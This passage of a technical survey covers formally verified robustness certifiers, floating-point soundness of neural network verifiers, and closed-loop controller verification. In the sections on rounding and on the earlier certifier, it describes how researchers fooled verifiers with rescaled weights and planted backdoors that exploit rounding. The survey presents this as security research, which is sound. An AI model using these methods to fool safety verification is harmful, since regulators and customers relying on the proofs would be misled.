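In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) proved the code itself correct, for a much simpler method. They wrote their certifier in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in program verifier. The certifier proves robustness from a limit on how fast the network's scores can change. If moving the input by a distance d changes the gap between two scores by at most L·d, then no input within distance ε can reverse a lead of more than L·ε. With L = 5 and ε = 0.3, for example, a lead of 2 is enough because L·ε is 1.5.

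The certifier computes L by multiplying together upper bounds on the operator norms of the layers' weight matrices. A matrix's operator norm is the most it can stretch a vector, and an underestimate would make L too small. ReLU never increases distances, so it needs no factor in the product. To bound the norm of a weight matrix M, the certifier repeatedly replaces the matrix with its transpose times itself, which squares the norm each time. The square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries is never less than its norm, so the certifier computes this quantity after k rounds and takes k further square roots to get an upper bound on the norm of M. For a diagonal matrix with entries 4 and 3, whose norm is 4, the bound is 5 at first, 4.28 after one round and 4.05 after two.

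The researchers also examined an earlier, unverified certifier by Leino and colleagues, whose training method they used, and found three flaws that an attacker could exploit:

- To avoid dividing by zero, the code added a tiny constant to the length of a vector. In a network with very small weights, this constant made the estimated norms far too low.
- If all the scores for an input were equal, the code certified the result as robust at any distance, even though such an input lies exactly on the boundary between classes.
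- Rounding could reduce L to 0 for a network with tiny weights, after which the code certified everything.

To exploit the first flaw, the researchers repeatedly halved the weights in one layer of an ordinary digit classifier and doubled those in the next, which leaves the network's function essentially unchanged. The certifier then reported 98.42% of the 10,000 test images as correctly classified and robust at a distance of 1.58. For 8,682 of the certified images, the researchers found a change within that distance that altered the classification.

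The Dafny proof rules out all three flaws, and the verified program is almost as precise as the unverified one. On a digit classifier trained for this kind of certification, it certified 95.74% of test images at ε = 0.3, against 95.76% for the unverified program. Computing the bounds took 17 minutes for this network and 19 hours for a network that classifies small colour photographs. After that, each result takes about 8 milliseconds, so all 10,000 digit images need less than 20 minutes, including the initial computation. The Imandra checker averages about 25 seconds per proof, so 10,000 certificates would take nearly three days, although the networks and properties are different.

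This is the strongest argument for verifying the tool once. However, the method proves only robustness, and it works well only on networks trained to have small values of L. The colour-photograph network was only 57.7% accurate, about 30 percentage points below the most advanced networks of this type. The certifier supports only fully connected ReLU layers without biases, the constants that most networks add to each neuron's weighted sum. Its proof also takes some standard facts of linear algebra as axioms and assumes that the deployed network computes with real numbers.

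### The speed of verified code

The Dafny program is slow partly because it calculates with exact fractions. A follow-up paper, *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026), uses 64-bit floating-point arithmetic instead and tracks the rounding error, which makes the norm calculation orders of magnitude faster. Murray proved in the proof assistant Rocq that the computed bound never falls below the true norm. But the experiments used a separate Python program that, unlike the Dafny one, is not verified, so a mistake in translating the theory into Python could still produce a false result.

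George and colleagues timed one step of designing a controller in ordinary PyTorch code and in TorchLean's bit-by-bit arithmetic. The step took 0.015 seconds in PyTorch and 1,212 seconds in TorchLean, about 80,000 times as long. TorchLean can also run on graphics processors, but its proofs don't cover the code that does this. A verifier that settles thousands of cases at a time on a graphics processor would be impractical with anything like an 80,000-fold slowdown, so a useful proof would have to cover the fast code.

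Browne, Lee and Salvi (2026), in *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe*, have begun to close this gap. For each of 30 standard neural-network operations written in PyTorch, a language-model agent had to write a GPU routine and prove in Lean that the routine computes the same function as the TorchLean specification in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic. The process exposed errors that had passed ordinary tests and that a proof about real numbers would also have missed.

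The Lean proofs treat the routine's parallel parts as if they ran in sequence, so a separate tool has to establish that those parts do not interfere with one another. The guarantee also depends on the program that translates the routine into Lean, on an SMT solver, and on functions such as the exponential giving the same results in the original routine and its Lean translation. Browne and colleagues chose operations their translator could handle and did not aim for speed. The same approach might one day cover the routines that compute a verifier's bounds, but those would have to be fast as well as proven correct.

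### What remains trusted under each route

The table compares the trusted base under four ways of accepting an UNSAT verdict. "Proven" means that a machine-checked proof covers the item.

| Item | Bare verdict | Certificate, ordinary checker | Certificate, verified checker | Verified tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soundness of the method | Paper proof | Paper proof of a simpler method | Proven | Proven |
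| Verifier's code | Trusted | Not trusted | Not trusted | Proven |
| Checker's code | None | Trusted | Proven | None |
| External solver | Trusted if the verifier uses one | Gurobi for some formats, none for Marabou's | None | Depends on the tool |
| Proof assistant or program verifier, and any axioms | None | None | Trusted | Trusted |
| Compiler and processor | Trusted | Trusted | Trusted | Trusted |
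| Program that reads the network and query | Trusted | Trusted | Trusted | Trusted in current tools |
| Formula, rounding in the deployed network, model of the surroundings | Trusted | Trusted | Trusted | Trusted |

The last column describes a tool whose running code has been proved correct, as the Dafny certifier's has. ProveSound changes only the entry for the method. Murray's Rocq proofs also cover rounding in the deployed network, if its arithmetic follows the standard floating-point model. In both cases, the verifier's code must still be trusted without proof.

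Both verified routes replace trust in one specialised program with trust in a proof assistant or program verifier. This is usually an improvement, because many unrelated projects use the same proof software, so there have been more chances to find its errors.

Mistakes in reading the input files remain possible, but further proofs could rule them out. TorchLean's test on competition queries begins with a Python script that converts the network and the query into another format, and a mistake there would lead to a correct proof about the wrong problem. *VNN-LIB 2.0* formalises the query language in the proof assistant Agda, which gives developers a precise definition to use in proving such a program correct.

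Since a verified checker and a verified tool have almost the same trusted base, the choice between them is mainly practical. Developers can change a verifier without affecting the proof about its checker, whereas each change to a verified tool may require a new proof. A checker can also work with several verifiers. Certificates are therefore better for complex tools that are still improving quickly, such as α,β-CROWN. A verified tool is better when the method is simple and stable and people need thousands of results from it.

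### AI and the cost of proofs

Tobler and colleagues cite experience that verifying a program has typically taken about ten times as much effort as writing it. AI that writes machine-checked proofs could remove most of this effort, because a proof assistant checks a proof the same way whether a person or an AI wrote it.

AI already does some of this work for verifiers. Murray developed the Rocq proofs with Claude Code and ChatGPT, then audited the definitions, axioms and main theorem statements. In *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters* (2025), a language model proposes new bounding rules, and a checker built on ConstraintFlow returns counterexamples until a rule passes or the attempts run out. In *LLM2Cert* (2026), Lean proofs establish once that certain conditions imply a property. A language model then proposes certificates, and an SMT solver or Lean checks that each one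 satisfies those conditions.

If AI can also redo a proof whenever developers change the code, the main practical argument against verified tools becomes much weaker. People will still have to read the definitions and the theorem, as Murray did, because a proof assistant will accept a correct proof even if the theorem leaves out something important.

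## Whether a proof about real numbers covers the network that runs

Deployed networks compute with floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of digits, so rounding can break a property that a verifier has proved over the real numbers. Cordeiro and colleagues would accept as a remedy either verifying the program that runs or showing that guarantees about the idealised network extend to it, though neither is routine yet.

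### Rounding and the order of addition

A double-precision number has 53 significant binary digits. It can represent 2^53 exactly but not 2^53 + 1, because the next representable number is 2^53 + 2. The true value of 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 is 1.

- If the computer adds 1 first, it rounds 2^53 + 1 back to 2^53, and subtracting 2^53 leaves 0.
- If it subtracts first, it gets 0, and adding 1 gives 1.

Floating-point addition is not associative, so the result depends on how the computer groups the terms. A neuron may add thousands of products, and the grouping depends on the software library, the processor and how a graphics card divides the work. Even ten numbers can be added two at a time in more than 34 million ways.

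A single rounding changes a number by at most one part in 2^53 in double precision, or one part in 2^24 (about 17 million) in single precision. But the error in a sum grows with the size of the terms, so when large terms cancel, as in the example, the error can be as big as the result. Trained networks rarely depend on such cancellations, but someone who chooses the weights can create them.

### Rounding inside the verifier

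The complete verifier MIPVerify turns each query into an optimisation problem and passes it to a general-purpose solver. The solver uses floating-point arithmetic, and users have little control over the order of its operations. Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, built small networks for which the solver's rounding hides a counterexample. They tried 8,500 combinations of settings with three solvers, including Gurobi, and every time MIPVerify wrongly reported that there was no counterexample.

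They then hid a backdoor, a fault that an attacker can trigger at will, in a classifier of handwritten digits. Brightening one corner pixel slightly made the network answer with the next digit up. The query allowed a change of that size to every image, so MIPVerify should have found a counterexample for each one. It reported errors on 4.38% of the test images, the same as for the network without the backdoor.

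In this attack, the deployed network did what real arithmetic predicts, and the verifier was wrong. Checking a certificate in exact arithmetic would expose the false step in the solver's derivation. A verifier can also avoid such errors by always rounding its lower bounds down and its upper bounds up.

As a simpler defence, Zombori and colleagues propose changing every weight at random by up to one part in a billion before verification. The ordinary digit classifier's accuracy stayed at 98.11%. The backdoor relied on an exact cancellation, so the change disabled it in about half of cases. In a copy where it still worked, MIPVerify now found it on 98.3% of the test images. The researchers offer this only as a defence against their own attack and expect that other numerical attacks are possible.

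### A verifier and a network with different precision

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) trained two ordinary image classifiers and did not alter their weights afterward. The classifiers ran in single precision, while the solver inside MIPVerify used double precision. Jia and Rinard darkened test images until MIPVerify could only just prove that their classifications were robust, then searched the permitted range around each image for one that the running network classified differently.

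The experiment used 32 images from each of two datasets and five ways of computing a convolution, all available in the PyTorch library. The search succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases. It succeeded in 32 of the 64 cases that used Winograd convolution, a fast method with larger rounding errors, and in 50 of the 256 cases that used the other four methods. The same weights can therefore satisfy a property under one method and violate it under another, so a robustness claim is incomplete unless it specifies how the network will be run.

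False proofs were harder to obtain from CROWN, which uses linear bounds without splitting. CROWN proved 29 of the 32 original digit images robust but none of the darkened ones, because its bounds are so loose that it fails to prove a property well before the property becomes false. This looseness is not a reliable safeguard, since Jia and Rinard obtained false proofs from CROWN for all five methods when they chose the weights as well as the inputs.

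### A proof about a different function

Suppose a verifier makes no mistakes at all about the real-valued network. Its result may still be false of the deployed one, which is why it helps to separate two meanings of "sound":

- A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds always contain the output that the network would give in exact arithmetic.
- It is practically sound if its bounds contain every output that the deployed network can give, with the precision and order of operations of its actual environment.

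Interval arithmetic can be theoretically sound without being practically sound. If an interval calculation for the sum above subtracts first, no rounding occurs to widen the result, and it returns the interval from 1 to 1, which is correct for the real value. A network that adds in the other order outputs 0, which is outside that interval. If the interval calculation had followed the network's order and rounded outward, it would have returned the interval from 0 to 2, which contains both results. A verifier that rounds outward is therefore practically sound only if it uses the same order as the network or allows for every order.

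Checking a certificate in exact arithmetic does not solve this problem, because the certificate's multipliers prove only that no counterexample exists over the real numbers. In the example, the check would confirm that the sum is 1, even though the deployed network outputs 0. Zombori and colleagues write that "striving for precision is a wrong direction", since real networks are not precise either.

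Murray tested this on the certifier written in Dafny, which has a machine-checked proof and computes exactly, so its own rounding cannot cause errors. Its bounds are loose, but not loose enough to absorb the network's rounding. Murray found false certificates for all three networks on which Tobler and colleagues had evaluated the certifier, although only at tiny distances, between 0.00000004 and 0.000002 in single precision.

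Murray then altered the networks so that their behaviour in real arithmetic stayed almost the same but their rounding errors grew, about a millionfold for the digit classifier. The altered digit classifier was 98.33% accurate, compared with 98.40% before, and the certifier approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images at the usual distance of 0.3. For 24 of the approved images, Murray found an image within that distance that the running network classified differently. Murray also found counterexamples for 204 approved images with a clothing classifier and for 370, or 7.9% of those approved, with a classifier of colour photographs. These counts are minimums because the search can miss counterexamples.

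An attacker can also plant a backdoor that is triggered by the computing environment. Murray's survey of earlier work describes backdoors that respond to the order of summation or the precision of the arithmetic, not to any feature of the input. A network with such a backdoor can behave well on one machine and misclassify on another. A proof about the real-valued network does not account for either machine's arithmetic, and tests on the first machine would not reveal the fault on the second.

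### Counterexamples that depend on the machine

Rounding can also cause problems without an attacker. Wu (2025) told participants in the message *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report* that some inputs had violated a property on one machine but not on another. The organisers therefore published two sets of results. One accepted a counterexample only if it violated the property with no tolerance when they reran it, and the other allowed a tolerance of one in a million.

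Only fifth and sixth place swapped in the ranking, but the tallies by Kaulen and colleagues show that the tolerance turned 433 UNSAT verdicts from correct to incorrect. Of these, 382 came from SobolBox, which samples the network without proving anything, and 51 came from four real verifiers. Those 51 may still be valid proofs of the properties as written, because a tolerance makes more inputs count as counterexamples and can make a true property false under the relaxed check.

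Ladner and colleagues describe how the 2026 rules try to avoid this. A counterexample's input must now meet the input constraints exactly. If the network's output for that input, computed with the organisers' fixed version of the software, violates the property with no tolerance, the counterexample counts and tools that answered UNSAT lose points. If the output falls short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool that found the counterexample still gets full points, but tools that answered UNSAT keep theirs, so two contradictory verdicts on the same query can both earn full points.

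The organisers admit that the rule is a compromise. The reference output is itself rounded, so a counterexample very close to the boundary may pass or fail depending on numerical details. Fixing the software makes the decision reproducible, but whether a counterexample is valid still depends on the implementation. A verifier could also be penalised for proving a property that is true over the real numbers if the reference network rounds to the wrong side of the boundary. The competition poses queries about the real-valued network but checks answers against the rounded one, which works as long as few queries fall close to the boundary.

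### Verifiers that account for rounding

PyRAT's developers say it maintains "floating-point soundness". According to Murray's survey, PyRAT protects its own calculations against rounding, but the survey does not list it among the tools that cover rounding in the deployed network. The table uses the survey's classification.

| Verifier | Rounding in its own calculations | Rounding in the deployed network |
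|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, Marabou, NeuralSAT, nnenum, CORA, NNV | Not covered | Not covered |
| PyRAT | Covered | Not listed as covered |
| Dafny certifier | None, because it computes exactly | Not covered |
| ERAN | Covered | Covered |
| Murray's certifier | Covered | Covered for standard floating-point arithmetic |

Murray's certifier extends the Dafny method, which approves an input if the lead of the top score is greater than L·ε. A larger L would not make that test safe, because rounding can move the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Murray instead bounds the rounding error separately and requires

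measured lead − L·ε − E1 − E2 > 0.

E1 bounds the error in the lead measured at the original input, and E2 bounds the error at any other input within distance ε. In the earlier example, with L = 5, ε = 0.3 and a lead of 2, the margin left to cover both errors is 2 − 5 × 0.3 = 0.5. The bounds hold for any order of addition. On the altered networks, the error bounds are so large that the certifier approves nothing, which is correct for the images that Murray had refuted.

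Accounting for rounding affects some tasks much more than others. It lowered the share of approved images from 95.74% to 95.50% for digits and from 83.65% to 82.16% for clothing, but from 46.12% to 18.90% for colour photographs. A second run in double precision can show how large the rounding error at an image is, and using this information raised the figure for colour photographs to 32.95%. ERAN, an older tool that also covers the network's rounding, did much worse in its single-precision mode. It verified 90.46% of the digit images but at most 0.02% of the images on each of four other networks.

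Lower precision is a harder problem. Many hardware accelerators use 16-bit numbers, where one rounding can change a number by one part in 2,048. For a layer with 3,072 inputs, the bound on the accumulated error can then exceed the sum itself. Neither Murray's certifier nor ERAN could certify a single image in 16-bit arithmetic. Some accelerators multiply in 16 bits but add in 32. Murray expects that modelling this would help, but it has not yet been done.

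Another approach is to translate the network into ordinary program code and check it with a general software verifier that understands floating-point numbers. This comes closest to verifying the program that runs. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports poor results on 912 queries. With basic settings, the verifier ESBMC solved 162 and made no mistakes, but ran out of time or memory on the rest. Another verifier, CBMC, solved 371 but gave wrong answers on 121. The largest network tested had only 170,000 parameters.

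### Changing the network or its environment

Engineers can also remove the mismatch by quantizing the network, which restricts its weights and signals to a limited set of evenly spaced values. Jia and Rinard explain why this can eliminate rounding errors. If every signal is a multiple of s and every weight a multiple of t, any sum of their products is a multiple of s·t. As long as the computer's error is less than half of s·t, rounding the sum to the nearest multiple gives the exact result, whatever the order of addition. The verifier and the deployed network then compute the same function.

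Removing real-valued parameters from a network can reduce its accuracy. A VNN-COMP benchmark contains three traffic-sign classifiers whose weights are mostly limited to +1 and −1. The two that also have some real-valued parameters recognise 96.5% and 95.3% of German signs, and the one without any recognises 81.5%. That last network also works on smaller images, which may explain part of the difference. For a small controller with few inputs, the loss may be acceptable, and an exact guarantee is worth more there.

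A less drastic option is to fix the execution environment. If the network always runs with the same library, on the same hardware and in the same order, the verifier has to cover only that order, and tests on that machine are informative. Reproducible behaviour does not make a proof about real numbers apply to the network, however, because the network still rounds. The result also stops applying if someone updates the library. Jia and Rinard ask the developers of sound verifiers to state which implementations their results cover. Zombori and colleagues add that the person who submits a network for approval may also control how it runs, so the approving authority would itself have to specify the environment.

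The remedy that fits most easily into current practice is a safety margin. If rounding changes the score h by at most E anywhere in the input set C, it is enough to prove

h(f(x)) > E for all x in C.

If the network's score in real arithmetic exceeds E throughout C, and rounding changes the score by at most E, then the deployed network's score is positive throughout C. An existing verifier can attempt to prove the first condition by raising its threshold from 0 to E, and a certificate can record the proof for an exact checker. This would cover both rounding in the network and errors inside the verifier.

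E is difficult to find. Jia and Rinard warn against verifying a network for ε = 0.1 and then claiming robustness for 0.09999, because nothing guarantees that the true error is smaller than the difference. Such a guess can be very wrong, as Murray shows with altered networks whose accuracy looks ordinary but whose rounding errors are enormous. E has to be derived by analyzing the particular weights and arithmetic. Murray does this for fully connected networks with ReLU and similar activations, but not yet for residual connections or functions such as tanh.

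### How far the danger depends on an adversary

For ordinary networks in single precision, the danger seems small. Murray tested the certificates of more than 22,000 test images on the three unaltered networks, at the usual distances, and found no counterexamples. The search could have missed some, but rounding errors in these networks are tiny and most images passed by a comfortable margin. Hatfield-Dodds's view that conclusions about real numbers are irrelevant to floating-point networks is too strong for cases like these, although the original proof does not show that the margin is large enough to cover the rounding errors.

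An adversary who controls only the inputs can do somewhat more. Jia and Rinard succeeded in about a quarter of cases, but they had to start from images that the verifier could barely prove robust. Complete verifiers are the most vulnerable because they can prove properties that hold by only a tiny margin. Requiring properties to hold by a margin based on a computed error bound would remove these cases.

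The risk is much greater when the adversary supplies the network. Zombori and colleagues hid a fault that affected every image, and Murray obtained false certificates for ordinary test images from a certifier with a machine-checked proof. A company that verifies a network it trained itself can treat single-precision rounding as a minor risk. A regulator or customer who receives a network from someone else should not accept a proof about real numbers unless it comes with a rounding analysis of those weights or the network is quantized and computes exactly.

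Low-precision arithmetic requires the same care even without an adversary. In 16-bit arithmetic, Murray found false certificates for unaltered networks at distances of up to 0.009, thousands of times larger than in single precision. These distances are well below the usual test distances of 0.141 to 0.3, but they are not negligible.

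## From a verified network to a safe controlled system

A learned controller runs in a closed loop, where each output changes the system's state and the new state becomes the next input. Safety depends on the combined effect of many successive outputs, so a verified bound on one output does not by itself show that the system will stay safe.

Suppose a small network steers a vehicle whose distance from the centre of its lane is x:

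u = ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x).

This always equals −x. A verifier can easily prove that u points back towards the centre, and that |u| ≤ 1 whenever |x| ≤ 1. If the next position is x⁺ = x + 0.1u, then x⁺ = 0.9x and the vehicle returns to the centre. If the same network, with the same verified properties, controls a vehicle that responds 25 times as strongly, then x⁺ = x + 2.5u = −1.5x, so each correction overshoots by more than the last and the vehicle leaves the road.

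Safety can also depend on how a person responds to a network's advice. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) presents the latest results of an annual competition for tools that verify closed-loop systems. In one benchmark, nine small networks advise a pilot how fast to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. For one starting descent rate, two tools proved that the aircraft stay apart if the pilot always chooses the middle of the permitted accelerations, but found a near-collision if the pilot always chooses the acceleration that brings the aircraft closer together.

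### Computing every reachable state

One way to prove closed-loop safety is to compute all the states that the system can reach. Let g(x, d) be the next state, where d is a disturbance such as wind and D is the set of disturbances considered possible. The tool starts from a set R_0 that contains every initial state and computes further sets such that

R_{t+1} ⊇ { g(x, d) : x ∈ R_t, d ∈ D }.

If none of the sets R_0, …, R_T contains an unsafe state, the system is safe for T steps. If some R_{t+1} also lies inside R_t, the system can never leave R_t, so the guarantee has no time limit.

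With a disturbance d, assumed to satisfy |d| ≤ 0.1, the example becomes x⁺ = x + 0.1u + d = 0.9x + d. From any state with |x| ≤ 1, the term 0.9x lies between −0.9 and 0.9, so x⁺ lies between −1 and 1. A vehicle that starts in the set |x| ≤ 1 therefore never leaves it.

This calculation relies on u being exactly −x. A tool that uses only the range −1 ≤ u ≤ 1 gets |x⁺| ≤ 1.2 and has to start the next step from this larger set. Its bound grows from r to 1.1r + 0.1 at every step and exceeds 4 after ten steps, although |x| never exceeds 1 in the real system. Linear bounds avoid this growth. The line (1 − x)/2 above ReLU(−x) and the line αx below ReLU(x) give x⁺ ≤ 1.1 − 0.1α, which equals 1 when α = 1.

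Physical systems move continuously, but a controller usually reads the state at fixed intervals and holds its output in between. The tool therefore also has to enclose the motion between readings. Several tools do this with Taylor models, which combine a polynomial that approximates the motion with an interval that contains the error. CROWN-Reach, which extends α,β-CROWN to closed loops, symbolically combines Taylor models with linear bounds on the network.

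### Lyapunov functions and barrier certificates

The other approach is to find a function of the state that rules out unsafe behaviour without anyone having to follow the system through time. A Lyapunov function V works like a measure of energy that falls at every step until the system comes to rest at a target state x*. For a system without disturbances, Li and colleagues require that

V(x*) = 0, V(x) > 0 for every other x, and V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) for some κ > 0.

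If these conditions hold on a set that the system cannot leave, every run that starts there converges to the target. In the example without wind, V(x) = x² works because V(0.9x) = 0.81x². For a continuous-time system, ẋ = f(x), the last condition becomes ∇V(x)·f(x) ≤ −κV(x), so the verifier also has to bound the gradient of V.

Verifiers such as α,β-CROWN accept only boxes as input sets, while the sets that a system cannot leave usually have curved boundaries of the form V(x) = ρ. Li and colleagues therefore choose a box Q around the target and check that every x in Q satisfies

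V(x) ≥ ρ, or both V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) and g(x) ∈ Q.

States outside the curved set satisfy the first alternative, so they cannot cause the proof to fail. The proof is also difficult close to the target, where both sides of the inequality approach 0 and even slightly loose bounds make it fail. For continuous time, the tutorial leaves out a small region around the target and proves only that the system enters this region and stays there. This is weaker than convergence, but it may be enough for a vehicle.

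A similar condition covers disturbances. If V(g(x, d)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) + v for every permitted d, and v ≤ κρ, then whenever V(x) ≤ ρ, the next value of V is at most (1 − κ)ρ + κρ = ρ. A system that starts in the set V(x) ≤ ρ therefore never leaves it. In the example, V(x) = |x| satisfies this with κ = 0.1 and v = 0.1. The smallest possible ρ is 1, which gives the set |x| ≤ 1, the same set that the reachability calculation gave.

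A barrier certificate proves safety without proving convergence. Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, look for a function B that satisfies three conditions:

- B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state x;
- B(x) ≤ 0 for every initial state x;
- ∇B(x)·f(x) < 0 wherever B(x) = 0.

A run can become unsafe only by crossing the boundary B(x) = 0 from below, but B is falling everywhere on that boundary. A system that moves in steps can jump over the boundary, so the last condition must instead require B(g(x, d)) ≤ 0 whenever B(x) ≤ 0. If the vehicle starts with |x| ≤ 0.5 and the road ends at |x| = 1, the function B(x) = |x| − 1 satisfies all the conditions for |d| ≤ 0.1.

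These conditions are all inequalities that must hold for every x in a set, so a network verifier can check them for a given candidate function. Finding a candidate is often the hard part.

### When the assumed disturbance is wrong

Suppose the wind is twice as strong as expected, with d = 0.2. The state x = 1 moves to 1.1, outside the set the vehicle was supposed to stay in. If the wind is steady, even a vehicle that starts at the centre passes 1 on the seventh step and then drifts towards 2. The proof is still valid, and a checker with exact arithmetic would still accept it, because the theorem covers only disturbances of up to 0.1. This assumed limit on disturbances is a small version of the world model in Guaranteed Safe AI.

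Engineers can allow for larger disturbances by accepting a weaker guarantee or a more forceful controller. The example controller can only keep |x| within ten times the largest disturbance, so a proof for |d| ≤ 0.2 would guarantee only |x| ≤ 2. Doubling the controller's output gives x⁺ = 0.8x + d, which keeps |x| ≤ 1 for disturbances of up to 0.2, but the vehicle has to steer twice as hard. In both cases, engineers also have to know that 0.2 is the right bound on the disturbance.

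In *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, Abate (2025) distinguishes several kinds of uncertainty about a system. More measurements can reduce uncertainty about a fixed quantity, such as a vehicle's mass, but they cannot remove random disturbances. Some components are black boxes that engineers know only from their inputs and outputs. A model can include ranges or probabilities for all of these, but the proof then depends on them being right.

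The ARCH-COMP benchmarks use heavily simplified models. The airplane model has mass 1 and gravity 1, and its control forces include the aerodynamic forces. The pendulum models have no friction. These simplifications are fine for comparing tools, but the results don't support conclusions about a real aircraft.

Less obvious assumptions can also change a result. The benchmark with a simple car model includes a small error in the acceleration. The tool JuliaReach treats this error as an unknown constant, so its proof does not cover an error that varies during the run. In the single-pendulum benchmark, the controller must bring the pendulum into a given range of angles within half a second and keep it there until one second has passed. Three tools proved that it does so if it reads the state every 0.05 seconds. A fourth, immrax, uses the same network and physics but models the controller as reacting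 continuously, and it found a run in which the pendulum arrives too late. The timing assumption therefore explains the different result.

### Neural networks as barrier functions

A person can guess a barrier function for a system with one variable, but for larger systems researchers increasingly train a neural network to serve as the barrier function. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) explains that the main older method, sum-of-squares programming, generally works only if the dynamics and the barrier function are polynomials. Neural networks can represent many more shapes.

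Ordinary training tests the conditions only at sampled states, so a trained candidate may still violate one in a thin region between samples. The usual remedy is to have a verifier check the conditions over the whole state space after a learner trains the network on samples. If the verifier finds a counterexample, the learner adds it to the training data and retrains the network. This repeats until the verifier proves the conditions or time runs out. According to Abate, training needs only samples of the system's behaviour, while the verifier uses the full model. A correct simulator therefore cannot make up for wrong equations in that model.

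Vertovec and colleagues identify this verification step as the bottleneck, because the computation it needs grows with both the size of the network and the number of state variables. They extended linear bounds to the gradient of the barrier network and split the state space further wherever the bounds were too loose. This let them verify larger networks than SMT-based methods could.

Their method proves that a network is a *control* barrier function, which is a different claim from the safety of a particular controller. Let h = −B, so that h is at least 0 on the safe side. For a system ẋ = f(x) + G(x)u, the condition is that wherever h(x) ≥ 0,

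max over permitted u of ∇h(x)·(f(x) + G(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x)),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. This means that some permitted action keeps the system safe, but the learned controller may choose a different one. In the lane example with |d| ≤ 0.1, a safe action exists at x = 1, namely u = −1. A controller that always outputs 0 could still let the wind push the vehicle to 1.1. To benefit from the proof, engineers have to add a filter that replaces unsafe actions, or verify the condition for the actual controller.

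### Verification as part of training

Li and colleagues report that the train-and-verify loop typically needs a carefully designed starting point and may end with a network that is hard to verify. They recommend "certified training", which uses the verifier's bounds during training. These bounds come from ordinary matrix operations, so training can raise them by following gradients, just as it normally reduces an error. The program divides the state space into boxes, penalises each box whose lower bound is below 0, and splits boxes where training does not make enough progress. For a simulated drone that moves in two dimensions, the resulting model was five times faster to verify than one from the train-and-verify loop.

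Kranzlmüller and colleagues remove the separate verification step altogether. Their program passes whole sets of states through the barrier network in the form of zonotopes, a kind of symmetric polytope that is easy to multiply and add. The loss is the sum of three terms:

- for the unsafe states, the amount by which the lower bound of B falls short of a small positive number;
- for the initial states, the amount by which the upper bound of B exceeds 0;
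- for the boundary, the amount by which the upper bound of ∇B(x)·f(x) exceeds a small negative number.

The third term is the hardest, because the boundary B(x) = 0 moves whenever the weights change. After each change, the program splits the state space again, discards the parts where B cannot be 0, and covers the rest with zonotopes. Since all the bounds are sound, a total loss of 0 means that the three conditions hold everywhere, and training can stop. The proof assumes exact arithmetic, but the program is part of CORA, which, according to Murray's survey, does not guard its calculations against rounding.

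The researchers tested the method on 13 systems with two to nine state variables, using ten random starting networks for each. Set-based training found a valid barrier certificate in every run, taking 0.5 to 19 seconds on average per system. On a system with eight variables, FOSSIL, a tool that uses the train-and-verify loop, succeeded in 80% of runs and took 47.7 seconds on average, compared with 1.0 second for set-based training. But FOSSIL was faster on four of the 13 systems, and on one of them it took 0.1 seconds while set-based training took 19.

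The perfect success rate also depends on choosing suitable settings for each system. Kranzlmüller and colleagues tried 12 combinations of network design and splitting method on three of the systems. On a polynomial system with three variables, only two combinations succeeded in all ten runs, and two never succeeded. A failed run wastes time but cannot produce a false proof, because its loss never reaches 0.

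### Functions proposed by a language model

A language model can also generate candidates for the function. In *LLM2Cert*, the model writes them as ordinary formulas, and if the task includes a control input, it writes a formula for the controller too. The system therefore designs safe controllers and does not verify existing neural controllers.

In one example, the state has two variables and the dynamics contain a cosine. The system starts within 0.6 of the origin and must avoid a disc of radius 1 around the point (2, 2). The model proposed

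W(x) = 1 − x1² − x2²,

which is positive inside the unit circle, together with a controller that pushes both variables towards 0. SMT solvers quickly proved that the control values stay within their limits, that the starting region lies inside the circle and that the disc lies outside it. The remaining condition is that W increases everywhere on the circle, so that the state cannot cross it. Because of the cosine, only one solver could attempt this, and it reached its limit of 30 seconds. A language-model agent then wrote a proof in Lean, which passed on the third attempt. It shows that W increases at a rate of at least 0.3 on the circle.

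The researchers collected 105 such tasks, 25 of them with at least five state variables. The full system solved 81. It would have solved 63 with only the model's first proposals, and it solved 57 with SMT solvers alone and 60 with Lean alone. It solved eight of the 14 newly constructed tasks, which have many variables. Checking a successful candidate took an average of 2.5 seconds for polynomial systems and four minutes for the others, most of which needed Lean.

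The 81 solutions involved 296 separate conditions. Lean proofs cover 43 of them, and the other 253 depend on an SMT solver's UNSAT result, so the solvers remain part of the trusted base.

*LLM2Cert* also shows that a "verified" function may satisfy only a relaxed version of the conditions. Some earlier tools leave out the region around the target or let the solver use a small numerical tolerance. Five earlier methods solved 19 of 51 tasks by their own standards, but only 11 of those solutions met the exact conditions. All four solutions from Vertovec and colleagues' method met them.

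FOSSIL solved only eight of the 49 tasks it could attempt in this comparison, but on each of the 13 systems that Kranzlmüller and colleagues used, it succeeded in at least seven of ten runs. Readers can therefore learn little from success rates in this field unless they know which systems the researchers chose.

### The present reach of closed-loop verification

ARCH-COMP 2026 gives the best overview of what tools can prove about neural controllers. Four tools attempted 12 benchmarks. The table leaves out the aircraft-advice benchmark and two easy variants of the oscillating cart. Each number is the time in seconds a tool took to prove the property, "violated" means the tool found an unsafe run, and a dash means it reported no result.

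| Benchmark (state variables) | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | immrax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control (6) | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Oscillating cart (4) | 9.0 | 2.9 | 66 | – |
| Simple car (4) | 8.0 | 10.5 | 7.1 | – |
| Single pendulum (2) | 4.1 | 0.6 | 4.1 | violated |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller (4) | undecided | 67 | 825 | – |
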